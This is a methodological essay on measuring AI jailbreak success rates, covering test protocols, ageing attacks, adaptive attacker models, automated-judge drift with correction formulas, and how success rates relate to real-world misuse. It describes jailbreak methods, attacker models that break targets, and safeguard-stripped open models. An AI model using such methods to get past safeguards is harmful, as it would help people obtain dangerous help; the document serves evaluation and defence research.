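Comparing two rates is sound if it meets two conditions, which Chouldechova and colleagues call conceptual coherence and measurement validity. Conceptual coherence means that comparing the two true quantities would support the claim the tester wants to make. Measurement validity means that each published rate accurately measures its own quantity. A larger sample helps with neither, because it reduces only random error.

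Their main example is a published comparison of two attack methods on Llama 2 13B, a 2023 model from Meta. One method, which varied the model's sampling settings, succeeded on 89% of requests. The other, GCG, which adds a machine-optimised string of characters to the request, succeeded on 31%. But the first figure estimates α₃₉₂, because that method got eight replies under each of 49 settings, while the second estimates α₁. The comparison therefore doesn't meet the first condition, and the figures don't show which method is better.

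Repeating requests can produce a high success rate even without a jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, 50 times each, without a jailbreak. With sampling set to be very random, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had reached 88% on the same model, though with a different judge.

Those 160 requests also show how a test can fail the second condition. Models in the earlier study complied with 31% to 52% of them even when asked plainly and only once, which suggests that many weren't harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's usage policy. They found that a helpful answer would clearly break the policy for one request, seven were borderline, and two were clearly fine. A newer model that answered more of the harmless requests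 would be more useful but get a worse score.

Giving an older and a newer model the same test doesn't guarantee a valid comparison, because the test may have leaked into the newer model's training data. Valid comparisons can also use different tests. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of measuring toxic speech in Canada, which requires one definition but separate tests in English and French.

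### What each tester fixed

The table sets out the protocols behind the main series. A dash marks a missing detail.

| Test | Harmful requests | Attacker | Turn limit | Tries | Stopping rule | System tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale AI, 2024 | 240 from HarmBench | Skilled people | None | Up to three people per request | 30 minutes per person | Small open-weight model with an added defence, no filters |
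| Gray Swan, 2025 | 44 kinds of rule-breaking by agents | Contest participants | – | Many chats, each counted | End of the contest | Agents with safeguards on |
| Chang and colleagues, 2025 | 96 goals | GPT-3.5 Turbo, adaptive | Usually 5 to 10 | Five strategies per goal, each counted | – | Open-weight models |
| Young, 2025 | 100 from JailbreakBench | DeepSeek V3.1, adaptive | 5 | Up to six parallel conversations per request | First reply with the top harm score | Open-weight models on a cloud service, possibly with filters |
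| Conley and Chang, 2026 | Probably the same 96 topics | Unnamed, adaptive | – | About five per topic, each counted | – | Closed models without product filters |
| Timm and colleagues, 2026 | 360 in five domains | Fixed attacks | One message, sometimes a scripted follow-up | 1,500 attacks per model | Attack falls below a round's threshold | Developers' interfaces, filters included |
| UK AI Security Institute | Forbidden requests in one domain | In-house specialists | – | Hours counted instead | A universal jailbreak works | Full system, sometimes with inside information |

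Apart from the two Cisco studies, no two rows use the same requests. This affects the success rates because models resist some kinds of request better than others. Young found that MiniMax M2 complied with 70% of privacy requests but only 10% of violent ones. Its overall rate of 55% therefore depends partly on the mix of requests in JailbreakBench, where 60 of the 100 concern illegal activities, ten concern privacy and ten concern violence. With so few requests, the privacy and violence figures are rough, but a list made up mostly of violent requests would probably have made the same model look very safe.

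Rules on how many tries an attacker gets and when to stop can produce gaps just as large. GPT-OSS 20B had a success rate of 40% in Cisco's 2025 study and 78% in Young's. Cisco counted each of five strategies as a separate attack, while Young counted a request as broken once any of up to six conversations succeeded. If Cisco had counted a request as broken when any of the five strategies worked, its rate would have been between 40%, if the strategies all succeeded on the same requests, and 92%, if they succeeded independently. Young's 78% is inside that range, so the two results could reflect the same level of vulnerability.

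*Fair ASR* (2026) points out that many evaluations use the same requests and judge for every attack but keep each attack's original search settings, so the comparison is unfair because some attacks get far more tries than others. Nguyen and colleagues showed how much this can matter with two attacks on Vicuna-7B, an older open-weight model. An attack that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded on 64% of 50 requests, with up to 25 replies for each. An attack built on nested fiction succeeded on 32% with one reply. When both were limited to five replies, the rewriting attack trailed the nested-fiction attack by 50 percentage points. The researchers had also cut the rewriting attack from five parallel searches to one, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal.

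Some differences in protocol don't undermine a comparison because the direction of their effect is known. Timm and colleagues first screened Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at a medium reasoning level, and Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at a high one. More reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, so the medium setting should have made Claude and GPT easier to jailbreak. The team still found no universal jailbreak for either, so the difference in settings can't explain why those two models did better.

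### Bare models and full products

The last column of the table includes both bare models, which are protected only by their training, and full products, which add filters, a system prompt and perhaps account bans. Suppose a bare model gives a harmful reply in 30% of conversations and a filter catches 80% of those replies. The jailbreak success rate for the product is then 6%. If one tester publishes 30% for an old model without filters and another publishes 6% for its successor with them, successful jailbreaks seem to have become five times rarer, even if the models themselves are equally vulnerable.

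Researchers should test the full product to support claims about what an ordinary user can extract from a chatbot. The bare model is better for testing whether refusal training has improved, and for assessing open-weight models, whose users can leave the filters off. Businesses that build on a developer's API fall between the two cases, because they may get the developer's filters but have to write their own system prompt.

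Outside testers often can't tell whether they have measured a model alone or a model combined with added safety layers. Young reached the models through a cloud service and says the study can't separate the models' own resistance from the effect of safety layers in the interface. With closed models, it is hard for an outsider to guarantee that a test covers what Conley and Chang call the "base model".

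This also complicates retests of old models. A closed model released in 2025 may sit behind filters that its developer updated in 2026, so a retest can give a lower rate than the same test would have given at release. The difference matters little for comparing the training of two generations that now have the same filters, but it does matter to a tester who wants to know how safe the old product was when people were using it.

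### Fixed attacks age

A fixed set of attacks used to compare model generations gets easier to resist over time, because developers see attacks that circulate and train their models or filters against them. For this reason, Timm and colleagues mostly adapted the mechanism of a public attack instead of copying its wording. Private sets can also become easier to resist if the tester shares them with developers, as Gray Swan does with the sponsors of its competitions.

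Young argues that possible leaks of JailbreakBench into training data make the results conservative, since a model that has seen the requests and still complies must be weak. This is reasonable for the six models with attack success rates of 96% or more, but not for the four that resisted, which may have done so partly because they had seen the requests in training.

Selecting attacks that worked on an older model creates a second kind of ageing, even if no developer ever sees the set. Suppose two models are equally resistant, and each of 1,000 conversations has a 20% chance of working on either one. About 200 will work on the old model. A researcher who keeps only those will record a success rate of 100% for the old model and about 20% for the new one. If the original successes were pure luck, rerunning the set on the old model would also give about 20%, and the apparent progress would disappear.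 If the conversations exploited quirks of the old model, part of the gap would remain after a rerun, and it would still exaggerate the new model's resistance to attacks designed for the new model.

Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) built *MultiBreak* by generating candidate conversations, trying them on five target models and keeping the ones that succeeded often enough. The public set contains 10,389 scripted conversations of two to six turns, covering 2,665 harmful aims. Selecting for success makes it a hard test in 2026, but models' scores on it will probably improve faster than their actual resistance to jailbreaks.

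### Adaptive attackers improve

An adaptive attacker avoids much of this problem, since it can drop tactics that no longer work. But an automated attacker is a language model, and testers tend to replace it with a newer one. Young replaced the original Tempest attacker with DeepSeek V3.1, and cites a study in which attacks succeeded more often when the attacking model was larger relative to its target (a correlation of 0.51). Gray Swan trains its automated attacker on strategies from its competitions and adapts it to each customer's model, so the attacker should improve with every contest. If the attacker and the target improve at the same pace, the success rate stays flat and doesn't reflect the target's improvement.

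Song and colleagues also measured how much an attacker can improve against an unchanged target. They retrained their attack generator in rounds, each time adding the conversations that had worked. Against a single Qwen2.5 model, the success rate rose with every round and passed 50% within five rounds. In another test, with Mistral-7B, training the attacker instead of only prompting it raised the success rate from 2% to 25%. These gains are larger than almost any change between successive models in the published series.

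Switching to a newer fixed set has the same effect. Attacks from MultiBreak succeeded against GPT-4.1 mini up to 34.6 percentage points more often than those from the next most effective set. A tester who changed sets between two releases could report a large drop in safety for a model that hadn't changed.

### A grid of models and attacks

To separate the two effects, a tester can run both the old and the new attack on both the old and the new model. The numbers here are invented:

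| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Old attack | 40% | 20% |
| New attack | 65% | 40% |

A tester who always uses the latest attack on the latest model publishes only two of these cells, 40% for the old model and 40% for the new one, so the success rate appears unchanged. But the new model's rate is 20 points lower than the old model's under the old attack and 25 points lower under the new one.

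The same thing in symbols: let R(m, a) be the success rate of attack a on model m. The published change splits into two parts,

R(new, new) − R(old, old) = [R(new, old) − R(old, old)] + [R(new, new) − R(new, old)].

The first bracket is the effect of changing the model, and the second is the effect of changing the attack. With these numbers they are −20 and +20, which add up to zero. Changing the attack first gives +25 for the attack and then −25 for the model. The size of the model's improvement therefore depends a little on which attack is used to measure it, but the model improves in both calculations.

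The grid can also show that an attack is outdated. Suppose the old model's rates were still 40% under the old attack and 65% under the new one, while the new model's were 5% and 60%. The old attack alone would suggest that the developer had nearly solved the problem. The small drop under the new attack would show that most of this apparent progress came from patching one known attack.

If the attacker is adaptive, testing "the old attack" should mean running the old attacking program live against each model with the same budget. Replaying its old conversations would be a much weaker test. If the new attack's inventors tuned it on the new model, it will tend to understate that model's progress, just as attacks tuned on the old model overstate it.

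Much of the published evidence covers only some combinations of attacker and model. Franco's rates for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 come from an older attacker on the older model and a newer attacker on the newer one. Young's comparison with the original Tempest results also changes both attacker and model, and the models come from different developers. Cisco, with four pairs of models, and FAR.AI, with Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5, each ran the same attacks on both models in a pair. Their results are better evidence about the models, but only for the one set of attacks each used.

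Zhang and colleagues come closest to a full grid of attacks and models, because they ran attacks of different ages on both GPT-4o and GPT-5. GPT-5 resisted all of them better than GPT-4o did. Crescendo, from 2024, lost more of its effectiveness on GPT-5 than XTeaming, from 2025, which is what we would expect if attacks become less effective with age. The results for the study's other three attacks don't clearly track their age, so this is only a hint. All five attacks were also public before OpenAI released GPT-5. Testing both models with an attack invented since then would be much more informative.

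### Whether the attacker should change

Some people would object that holding the attacker fixed is artificial, because real attackers change their methods. NIST argues for competitions on the grounds that real adversaries keep looking for new attacks and tailor them to particular targets and defences. The Gray Swan co-founder warns about static tests for the same reason in *Current State of AI Agent Security*.

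The objection is right about whether an attacker today is more likely to succeed than an attacker a year ago. The diagonal of the grid shows this comparison. In the invented example, the success rate there stays at 40% because attackers and defenders have improved equally, so today's attacker is no more likely to succeed.

The developer's work still had an effect, because today's attacker would succeed 65% of the time without the new safeguards. A row of the grid measures that difference, so it is the relevant comparison for whether newer models resist better. Judging the models by the diagonal would wrongly suggest that safety work has stalled. The top row, however, is too optimistic as a forecast of misuse.

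A tester who changes the attacker over time also needs a rule for choosing each new one, such as the best public method that a fixed budget can run each November. Without such a rule, results from new attackers on new models partly reflect the tester's own skill and budget or, in Gray Swan's case, the size of the prizes. Ulurmak and Kurban recommend setting the number of tries in advance and following panels of models over time with every version locked, which would cover comparisons that keep the attacker the same. A tester can make both kinds of comparison by running each new attacker on at least one old model.

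Young estimates that testing all ten models cost about $2,400 in computing. Adding Llama-3.1-70B, one of the three models in the original Tempest paper, would probably have cost a few hundred dollars, since it is open-weight and still available to download. Testing it would have shown how much stronger the new attacker was than the old one.

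## Automated judges that change between tests

Running the same attack on an old and a new model doesn't give a fair comparison if different judges score the replies. Having people read thousands of replies is expensive, so most large tests use a language model as the judge, and testers sometimes replace it with a newer one. Changing the judge can nearly double a published success rate even if the models tested are equally safe.

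### What a judge counts as success

A judge model gives each reply either a verdict or a score that the tester converts into a verdict using a cut-off. The result depends mainly on how the judge's written instructions define success.

Many early studies counted any reply without a refusal phrase as a successful jailbreak. Others used moderation filters, which look for harmful content. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) points out that neither method measures whether the attacker got help. A reply can avoid refusing and still be useless, it can be toxic without answering the question, and it can be dangerous while sounding polite.

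The third standard is accurate and usable help, and an influential attempt to get closer to it came from Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. They had tried to reproduce a published success rate of 43% on GPT-4 and found that the replies were mostly vacuous or incoherent. Their judge, StrongREJECT, scores each reply as

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2,

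where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. A refusal therefore scores zero, and so does a willing reply with nothing specific or convincing in it.

Souly and colleagues compared several judges with human ratings of 1,361 replies. The second column below shows how far each judge's average score was above or below the human average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The third shows how well each judge's ranking of attack methods matched the human ranking, where 1 is a perfect match.

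| Judge | Average error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | +0.484 | −0.39 |
| GPT-4 Judge | +0.208 | 0.16 |
| PAIR | +0.152 | 0.25 |
| OpenAI moderation filter | −0.161 | −0.10 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.013 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT, with written instructions | +0.012 | 0.85 |

Most of the older judges overstated success, and the search for refusal phrases even tended to rank the attacks in the wrong order. Souly and colleagues found that the attacks best at preventing refusals also tended to make the model's answers worse, so a judge that checked only for refusals gave high scores to attacks that produced poor answers. A series of tests that began by searching for refusal phrases and later switched to StrongREJECT would show a large fall in jailbreak success even if no model had improved.

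StrongREJECT still doesn't check accuracy. A wrong answer can be specific and convincing, and a judge without expertise in chemistry, say, may not notice.

### How often judges agree with people

Mu ran six jailbreak judges on the same two sets of human-labelled replies, using the same underlying language model for the five that need one. JADES, which splits a request into smaller questions and scores the reply on each, agreed with people most often, on 92.3% of replies in one set and 95.2% in the other. StrongREJECT came second, with 89.5% and 93.0%. JADES may have an advantage on the first set because its developers made it, but a rival judge's developers made the second.

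The second set contains 330 replies, none of them outright refusals, and people rated 73 as successful jailbreaks. The JailbreakBench judge matched the human ratings on 85.5% of the 330 replies. Mu's other figures imply that the judge flagged about 85 replies, 30 of them wrongly, and missed 18 real successes. Using this judge would give a success rate of 26% when the true rate was 22%. The two kinds of error partly cancelled out here, but they won't in every test.

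Automated judges can do much worse on multi-turn jailbreaks. Song and colleagues used a small GPT model and Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, to score replies to their MultiBreak conversations, and compared both judges' scores with human judgments on a sample.

| Model tested | Success rate, Llama Guard | Success rate, GPT judge | Llama Guard agrees with people | GPT judge agrees with people |
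|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 83.3% | 26.6% | 77% | 13% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.1% | 48.0% | 79% | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.2% | 63.0% | 93% | 46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 67.7% | 69.6% | 78% | 89% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 74.8% | 80.4% | 79% | 91% |

The DeepSeek model looks like either the most or the least vulnerable of the five, depending on which of the two judges is used. In the human-labelled sample for that model, the GPT judge disagreed with people only by missing successful jailbreaks, while Llama Guard flagged 60% of the replies that people considered harmless. Two newer judges still differed by about 30 percentage points on the DeepSeek and Qwen models.

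*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports even worse results. It compared four judges with 6,642 human labels and found that they did only slightly better than chance on average. But the labels cover only replies that a version of StrongREJECT had already flagged, so the study left out the plain refusals, which are easy to score. The replies also came from open-weight models with at most 32 billion parameters. The result therefore doesn't mean that half of all verdicts in a normal test are wrong. It does suggest that judges are unreliable on the doubtful replies, which matter most when few attacks succeed. People rated only 1,437 of the flagged replies as harmful, or about 22%. (The paper prints the percentages for harmful and harmless replies the wrong way round.)

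### How a new judge can double the success rate

Judge drift is a change in the measured success rate that comes from the judge or its instructions, not from the model tested. Suppose a developer has an old and a new model, and exactly 5% of attacks succeed against each. In the first year, the judge correctly flags 90% of successful attacks and wrongly flags 2% of failed ones. In the second year, the tester switches to a judge that correctly flags 95% of successful attacks but wrongly flags 8% of failed ones.

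| Out of 10,000 attacks | First judge | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 500 | 500 |
| Real successes caught | 450 | 475 |
| Failures wrongly flagged | 190 | 760 |
| Reported successes | 640 | 1,235 |
| Reported success rate | 6.4% | 12.4% |

False alarms account for nearly all of the increase that makes the new model seem almost twice as easy to jailbreak. There are 19 failed jailbreak attempts for every successful one, so a small change in the false-alarm rate affects the reported rate more than a similar change in the share of successes caught. If the true rate had fallen from 10% in the first year to 5% in the second, the reported rate would still have risen from 10.8% to 12.4%.

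A normal accuracy check might not reveal the problem. On a validation set with equal numbers of successes and failures, the two judges would be 94% and 93.5% accurate, so a tester could reasonably conclude that they were interchangeable.

If the error rates are known, the tester can work backwards to the true rate. Sensitivity is the share of real successes that the judge catches, and specificity is the share of failures that it correctly leaves unflagged. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

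true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

For the first judge, this gives (0.064 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.044 / 0.88, or 5%. For the replacement judge, the unrounded observed rate of 12.35% gives (0.1235 + 0.92 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.92 − 1) = 0.0435 / 0.87, also 5%.

Lee and colleagues also show that an imperfect judge overstates low rates and understates high ones. The first judge in the example overstates any true rate below about 17%, and its replacement overstates any below about 62%. A judge with the error rates that FAR.AI measured for its own would overstate rates below about 9%. Many recent results for the best-defended models are in the low range, where false alarms matter most. The rise of about five percentage points that Cisco measured from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 is no larger than the artificial rise in this example.

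### False alarms over a whole conversation

In many multi-turn tests, the attack succeeds if the judge flags any reply. With a false-alarm rate of 2% per reply and ten independent replies, the chance of at least one false success is

1 − 0.98^10 ≈ 18%.

With the replacement judge's 8%, it is 57%. If 5% of conversations really contain one harmful reply, the first judge would report a success rate of about 22% and the replacement about 59%.

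These figures are upper limits because false alarms tend to cluster within a conversation. A judge that misreads a model's harmless style once may misread it in every reply, in which case scoring ten replies carries little more risk of a false alarm than scoring one. Scoring only the final reply avoids any added risk from scoring more replies but misses jailbreaks that succeeded earlier in the conversation.

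Attacks that stop at the first flagged reply are especially vulnerable to false alarms. In Young's replication of Tempest, a single false alarm was enough to count a request as broken. Tests with many retries have the same weakness. One attack in *A Coin Flip for Safety* generated up to 10,000 replies per request. If 10,000 replies were all harmless, a judge with a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand would still count about ten as successes. In one comparison, that attack had the highest success rate before the study corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterwards.

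*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged replies for each request instead of stopping at the first. This would also help in multi-turn tests, though it requires more testing and could miss a model that complies only once.

### Why a judge's errors change

Souly and colleagues warned in 2024 that results from a hosted judge might not be reproducible if its provider changed it. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) measured how such changes affected the grading of student essays. All five version changes made the grading harsher or more lenient, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. Some model names were aliases that the provider could point to a different version, so the judge could change without the tester knowing. One judge, Claude Sonnet 4, became unavailable partway through the study.

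Newer judges aren't always stricter, which makes such changes harder to allow for. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had successive versions of three open-weight models score the same research proposals. The newer Qwen model was more lenient. The newer Mistral model gave 93% of the proposals the same score, though its written comments were still specific to each one. The newer Gemma model was stricter on a specially built test set, but not clearly stricter on ordinary proposals. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found that an upgrade doesn't reliably make a judge more accurate. None of these three studies used jailbreaks, so the size of the shifts may differ for jailbreak tests. But jailbreak rates can shift in the same way. Franco found that a change of panel lowered most of the rates for Claude models.

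A judge may also favour models from its own developer. The evidence is mixed:

- *aipsy-judge* (2026) compared three judges on the psychological safety of conversations. Gemini rated its own replies 4.14 on average, while the other two judges rated the same replies 3.16.
- *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found modest leniency towards a judge's own model family in 7,489 verdicts, after allowing for how strict each judge was overall.
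- *DistressBench* (2026) made a similar allowance and found no material favouritism. Its most lenient judge, Llama 4 Maverick, was lenient towards everyone.
- *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) cites a study of 20 judges in which eight favoured their own output and nine marked it down.

A judge's general leniency is probably a bigger problem than favouritism toward models from its own developer. In *aipsy-judge*, Gemini flagged a failure in 9.7% of turns in crisis conversations and Claude in 30.8%, a much larger gap than modest favouritism would produce. Song and colleagues' GPT judge reported its highest jailbreak success rate for a GPT model, the opposite of what we would expect from favouritism. A constant bias toward one developer's models would also largely cancel out when one judge compares two generations from that developer. It would distort comparisons between developers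 more, so using outside judges is still sensible. Franco's five judges come from five companies, none of which is Anthropic.

A judge can become less accurate even if nobody changes it, because the replies it scores change. *PromptOps* (2026) extends the term "judge drift" to this case. For example, OpenAI's newer models give safe partial answers, which are harder to score than flat refusals. In Mu's study, false alarms made up a larger share of the judges' positive verdicts on the set without refusals.

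Chouldechova and colleagues show how a judge's errors can make two equally vulnerable models look different. In their example, half of all attacks succeed on each model, and the judge correctly labels 80% of each model's replies. But it counts more failed attacks as successes on one model and misses more successes on the other, so it reports success rates of 60% and 46%. They also cite a real case in which judges often mistook a distinctive safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful answer, but rarely made this error with other models.

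Judging errors can distort even the better comparisons between model generations. Zhang and colleagues used the same three judges for GPT-4o and GPT-5, but the judges may have made different errors on GPT-5's partial answers. Such errors are unlikely to explain the whole improvement, since the Crescendo attack's success rate fell from 67.3% to 18.3%. If the true rate had stayed at 67.3%, the judges would have missed almost three quarters of the successful attacks on GPT-5. Judging errors could much more easily explain a change of a few percentage points.

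### Fixed judges, stored replies and new human labels

The simplest remedy is to keep the same judge. Testers can save a copy of an open-weight judge, such as the HarmBench classifier or the small version of StrongREJECT, and use it indefinitely. With a hosted judge, they depend on the provider to keep the version available. A fixed judge prevents drift from updates, but it can still misclassify new kinds of reply. If it fails to classify a new model's partial answers as harmful, the measured success rate will fall even if the model is no more resistant to jailbreaks.

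A tester who stores every conversation can rescore old replies with the new judge. This works even after the developer has retired the old model, and it costs far less than repeating the attacks. In the invented example, rescoring the first year's replies would raise that year's rate to 12.4% as well, and the apparent decline in safety would disappear. Franco kept every judge's verdict on each reply it scored, so other researchers could apply a different voting rule without running the judges again.

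Zhang and Yang explain that rescoring is often necessary because a new judge may rank the replies differently, and no adjustment to the old scores can reproduce that ranking. If the new judge is only harsher by a constant amount, a tester can adjust the old scores instead. Zhang and Yang propose a check that uses about 200 calls to the judge to decide whether to adjust the old scores, rescore everything or reject the new judge.

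Rescoring can't fully correct the results of adaptive attacks, because the first judge may have influenced the conversation. If that judge wrongly marked the third turn as a success and the attack stopped there, rescoring with a better judge can remove the false success, but it can't show whether the attacker would have succeeded by the tenth turn. Finding that out requires running the conversation again.

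The remaining problem is that a judge can make different errors on different models, and solving it requires human labels for each new model. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) used a fixed set of labelled replies to detect a change of judge in all 60 simulated runs. Because those replies never change, only the judge can shift their scores, but they also can't show how well the judge handles a new model's replies. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), testers can reuse a judge's measured error rates in the correction formula for another model only if the judge makes errors at the same rates there.

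Correcting a judge's success rate can take many human labels. With Lee and colleagues' formula for the uncertainty, 200 human-labelled failures would put the replacement judge's corrected rate at 5%, plus or minus about 4 percentage points. Narrowing that to 2 points would take about 850. For the first judge, 200 would be nearly enough, because it makes fewer false alarms. Labelled successes matter much less when the true rate is this low. Smaller checks can work for essay scores, where Sunkavalli found that 20 essays were enough to catch four of five version changes. But the two judges in the example would wrongly flag an average of 0.4 and 1.6 out of 20 failures, a difference too small to detect reliably.

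The sample also has to include replies that the judge didn't flag. *A Coin Flip for Safety* labelled only the flagged ones, which reveals false alarms but not missed successes. Including unflagged replies matters most when a judge reports no successes. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents in multi-turn conversations, points out that without independent human labels, a reported rate of 0% puts no limit on the true rate, since a judge that misses every success would also report 0%.

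Combining several verdicts doesn't reliably correct a judge's mistakes. When Yang and colleagues took the majority of five verdicts from a small Qwen model instead of using one, its accuracy rose only from 46.3% to 48.2%, because it kept making the same mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that different judges also share mistakes, and on some requests nearly all of them gave the wrong verdict.

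Human labels can also change if the labelling instructions do. StrongREJECT's labellers rated how successful a jailbreak each reply was. Labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* could count a reply as harmful even if its instructions wouldn't work, as long as the model had tried to comply. Switching from one standard to the other between two models would change the success rate even without an automated judge.

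## What success rates can say about future misuse

Even a perfect judge could establish only that a model gave forbidden help to a tester. For that help to cause harm, somebody has to want it, keep trying until they get it, be able to use it and escape detection. Jailbreak success rates measure a small part of what has to happen. Averaging them across models can also hide the easiest model to jailbreak that is good enough for the job, which is the one an informed attacker cares about most.

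### From a jailbreak to harm

*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), a study of how smaller wars could affect the dangers of AI, splits the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism into three factors: how often people attempt attacks, how often the attacks succeed, and how severe they are. A jailbreak is at most one step towards such an attack. For misuse of AI models, the same idea can be written with more steps:

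expected harm = N × a × u × (1 − d) × L.

N is the number of people who seriously try in a year, and a is the chance that one of them gets a compliant answer from some model before giving up. u is the chance that the answer is accurate and the person can act on it, d is the chance that someone then detects and stops them, and L is the average damage from a completed attack. Each factor applies only to people who got past the earlier steps. To isolate the effect of AI, a forecaster would also have to subtract the harm the same people would have done without it.

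| Step | What published jailbreak tests measure |
|---|---|
| How many people try | Nothing, since testers decide how many attacks to run |
| How long they persist | The hours or dollars that testers needed, not what criminals would spend |
| Which model they choose | Success rates for each model, but not attackers' choices |
| Whether the answer is accurate and usable | Little; GAO's testers checked whole plans, but most judges see only the replies |
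| Whether someone detects them | Little; GAO's testers had some accounts suspended |
| How much damage follows | Nothing |

The tests mostly help estimate a, and only for a stated amount of effort. Suppose a developer cuts the success rate per attempt from 10% to 1%. A thousand casual users make five attempts each, and ten determined ones make 300 each. If attempts were independent, about 420 people would have succeeded before the change and 59 after it, a fall of 86%. But nine or ten of the determined attackers would still succeed. If they are the people most likely to act on the answer, harm would hardly change. Bans could make a large difference, because the developer would have many chances to notice someone making 300 attempts.

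Some evidence on the other steps comes from outside jailbreak testing. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) reports that former members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram said in interviews in 2025 and early 2026 that they had begun using AI years earlier. So N is above zero for organised groups, although interviews can't show how many people try. N may also depend on a, since more people will presumably try if they hear that it works.

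The UK AI Security Institute asked non-experts to write laboratory protocols for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible one were 4.7 times as high for those using leading AI models as for those using only the internet, with a confidence interval from 2.8 to 7.9. For example, if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, about 54% of the AI group would have. The result suggests that usability, u, is not negligible for novices, although a feasible protocol is still far from a weapon.

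### Attackers can choose the weakest model

Suppose models A, B and C are equally capable and have jailbreak success rates of 1%, 1% and 30%. The average is 10.7%. If the developers of A and B halve their rates, the average falls to 10.3%, but an attacker who can choose among the models will use C and still succeed 30% of the time. Halving C's rate instead would lower the average to 5.7% and the attacker's best chance to 15%.

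The safeguards on A and B matter more if C is less capable. Suppose a compliant answer has a 50% chance of being good enough for the attacker's purpose if it comes from A or B, but only a 10% chance if it comes from C. With one try, C is still the best choice, with a 3% chance of a useful answer compared with 0.5% for A. With 300 independent tries, A becomes the best choice. The attacker would almost certainly get an answer from C, but it would be good enough only 10% of the time. They would have a 95% chance of getting an answer from A and a 48% chance of getting a useful one. Halving A's success rate per try would cut the chance of a useful answer to 39%. Strong safeguards on the most capable models therefore matter most for tasks that weaker models can't do.

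This is consistent with an argument in CTC Sentinel (2026), a counterterrorism journal published at West Point, that a model's capability sets the upper limit of the threat, and that within that limit the threat depends critically on which requests the model fulfills.

*Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2026) tested four reasoning models as attackers in ten-turn conversations with nine target models about 70 harmful requests. Claude 4 Sonnet gave a reply with the highest harm score for only two of the 70 requests, whichever model attacked it. GPT-4o did so for 43 and DeepSeek-V3 for 63. The overall success rate of 97.14% means that for 68 of the 70 requests, at least one of the 36 pairings of attacker and target succeeded. That rate applies to someone free to choose both the attacker and the target, and it describes any one model poorly.

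Some offenders choose the least protected models. Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, notes that people who generate child sexual abuse images favour open models because these run offline, where there is little moderation. Casper also found about 7,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face that people had explicitly retrained to remove safeguards.

The same problem affects a terrorism benchmark that Tech Against Terrorism published in July 2026. The benchmark tested 27 models with almost 2,500 single prompts, and around a third of the responses gave usable help, according to Deutscher Präventionstag's *Extremist exploitation of AI is no longer hypothetical* (2026). Open models without their safeguards complied with almost every request. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that three in five models failed. But the relevant rate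 for an attacker who knows about these open models is close to 100%.

Average success rates are more useful for predicting misuse by people who don't try several models. Someone who acts on impulse will probably ask whichever chatbot they already use, so an average weighted by each model's number of users would be a reasonable guide to how often such people get help. Published averages usually weight every model equally, which doesn't suit predictions about either these people or attackers who try several models.

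### How far open-weight models lag behind

The most capable models are mostly closed, so the value of their safeguards depends on how soon an open-weight model can do the same things. In its 2025 report, the UK AI Security Institute put the lag at four to eight months. The four-month figure comes from a general index of benchmarks. The eight-month figure, which the institute treats as an upper bound, comes from tests of how long a task a model can complete. The institute suggests the figures may differ because open models struggle more with long tasks, or because their developers optimise for well-known benchmarks. In later work on hacking, it estimated a lag of four to seven months.

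Long tasks are probably closer to serious misuse than exam-style benchmarks, so the eight-month lag may be the better guide for 2025. Neither measure tests dangerous abilities directly. A developer can also widen the lag in one domain by removing hazardous training data, as Moonshot did for hacking. Casper says curating the data makes models about ten times as resistant to tampering, but current techniques still withstand at most a couple of hundred steps of hostile retraining.

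The institute uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between defenders learning of a capability and malicious users being able to exploit it. Strong safeguards on the leading models can lengthen this buffer, giving governments time to strengthen their rules and defenders time to use the same capability, for example to find and fix software flaws. The institute doesn't expect safeguards to prevent all misuse, because the cost of building a model with any given capability keeps falling, and eventually someone will release one without good protection.

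Jailbreak rates for closed models can fail to show when the buffer ends. Suppose a closed model's rate stays at 1% for a year, and an open-weight model with the same ability appears after six months. The published rates would stay flat, but from month six an attacker could get the same help from the open-weight model almost every time. The buffer can also end early for skilled attackers, since the institute's experts have found universal jailbreaks in some of the newest closed models within hours.

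### AI models as attackers

Attackers' abilities can also change, particularly if they use a model to carry out the attack. In tests by Hagendorff and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 drew a response with the highest harm score from at least one target on 90% of requests, Grok 3 Mini on 87%, Gemini 2.5 Flash on 71% and Qwen3 235B on only 13%. Not every large reasoning model was an effective attacker. Qwen tended to reveal its tactics to the target and sometimes confused its role with the defender's.

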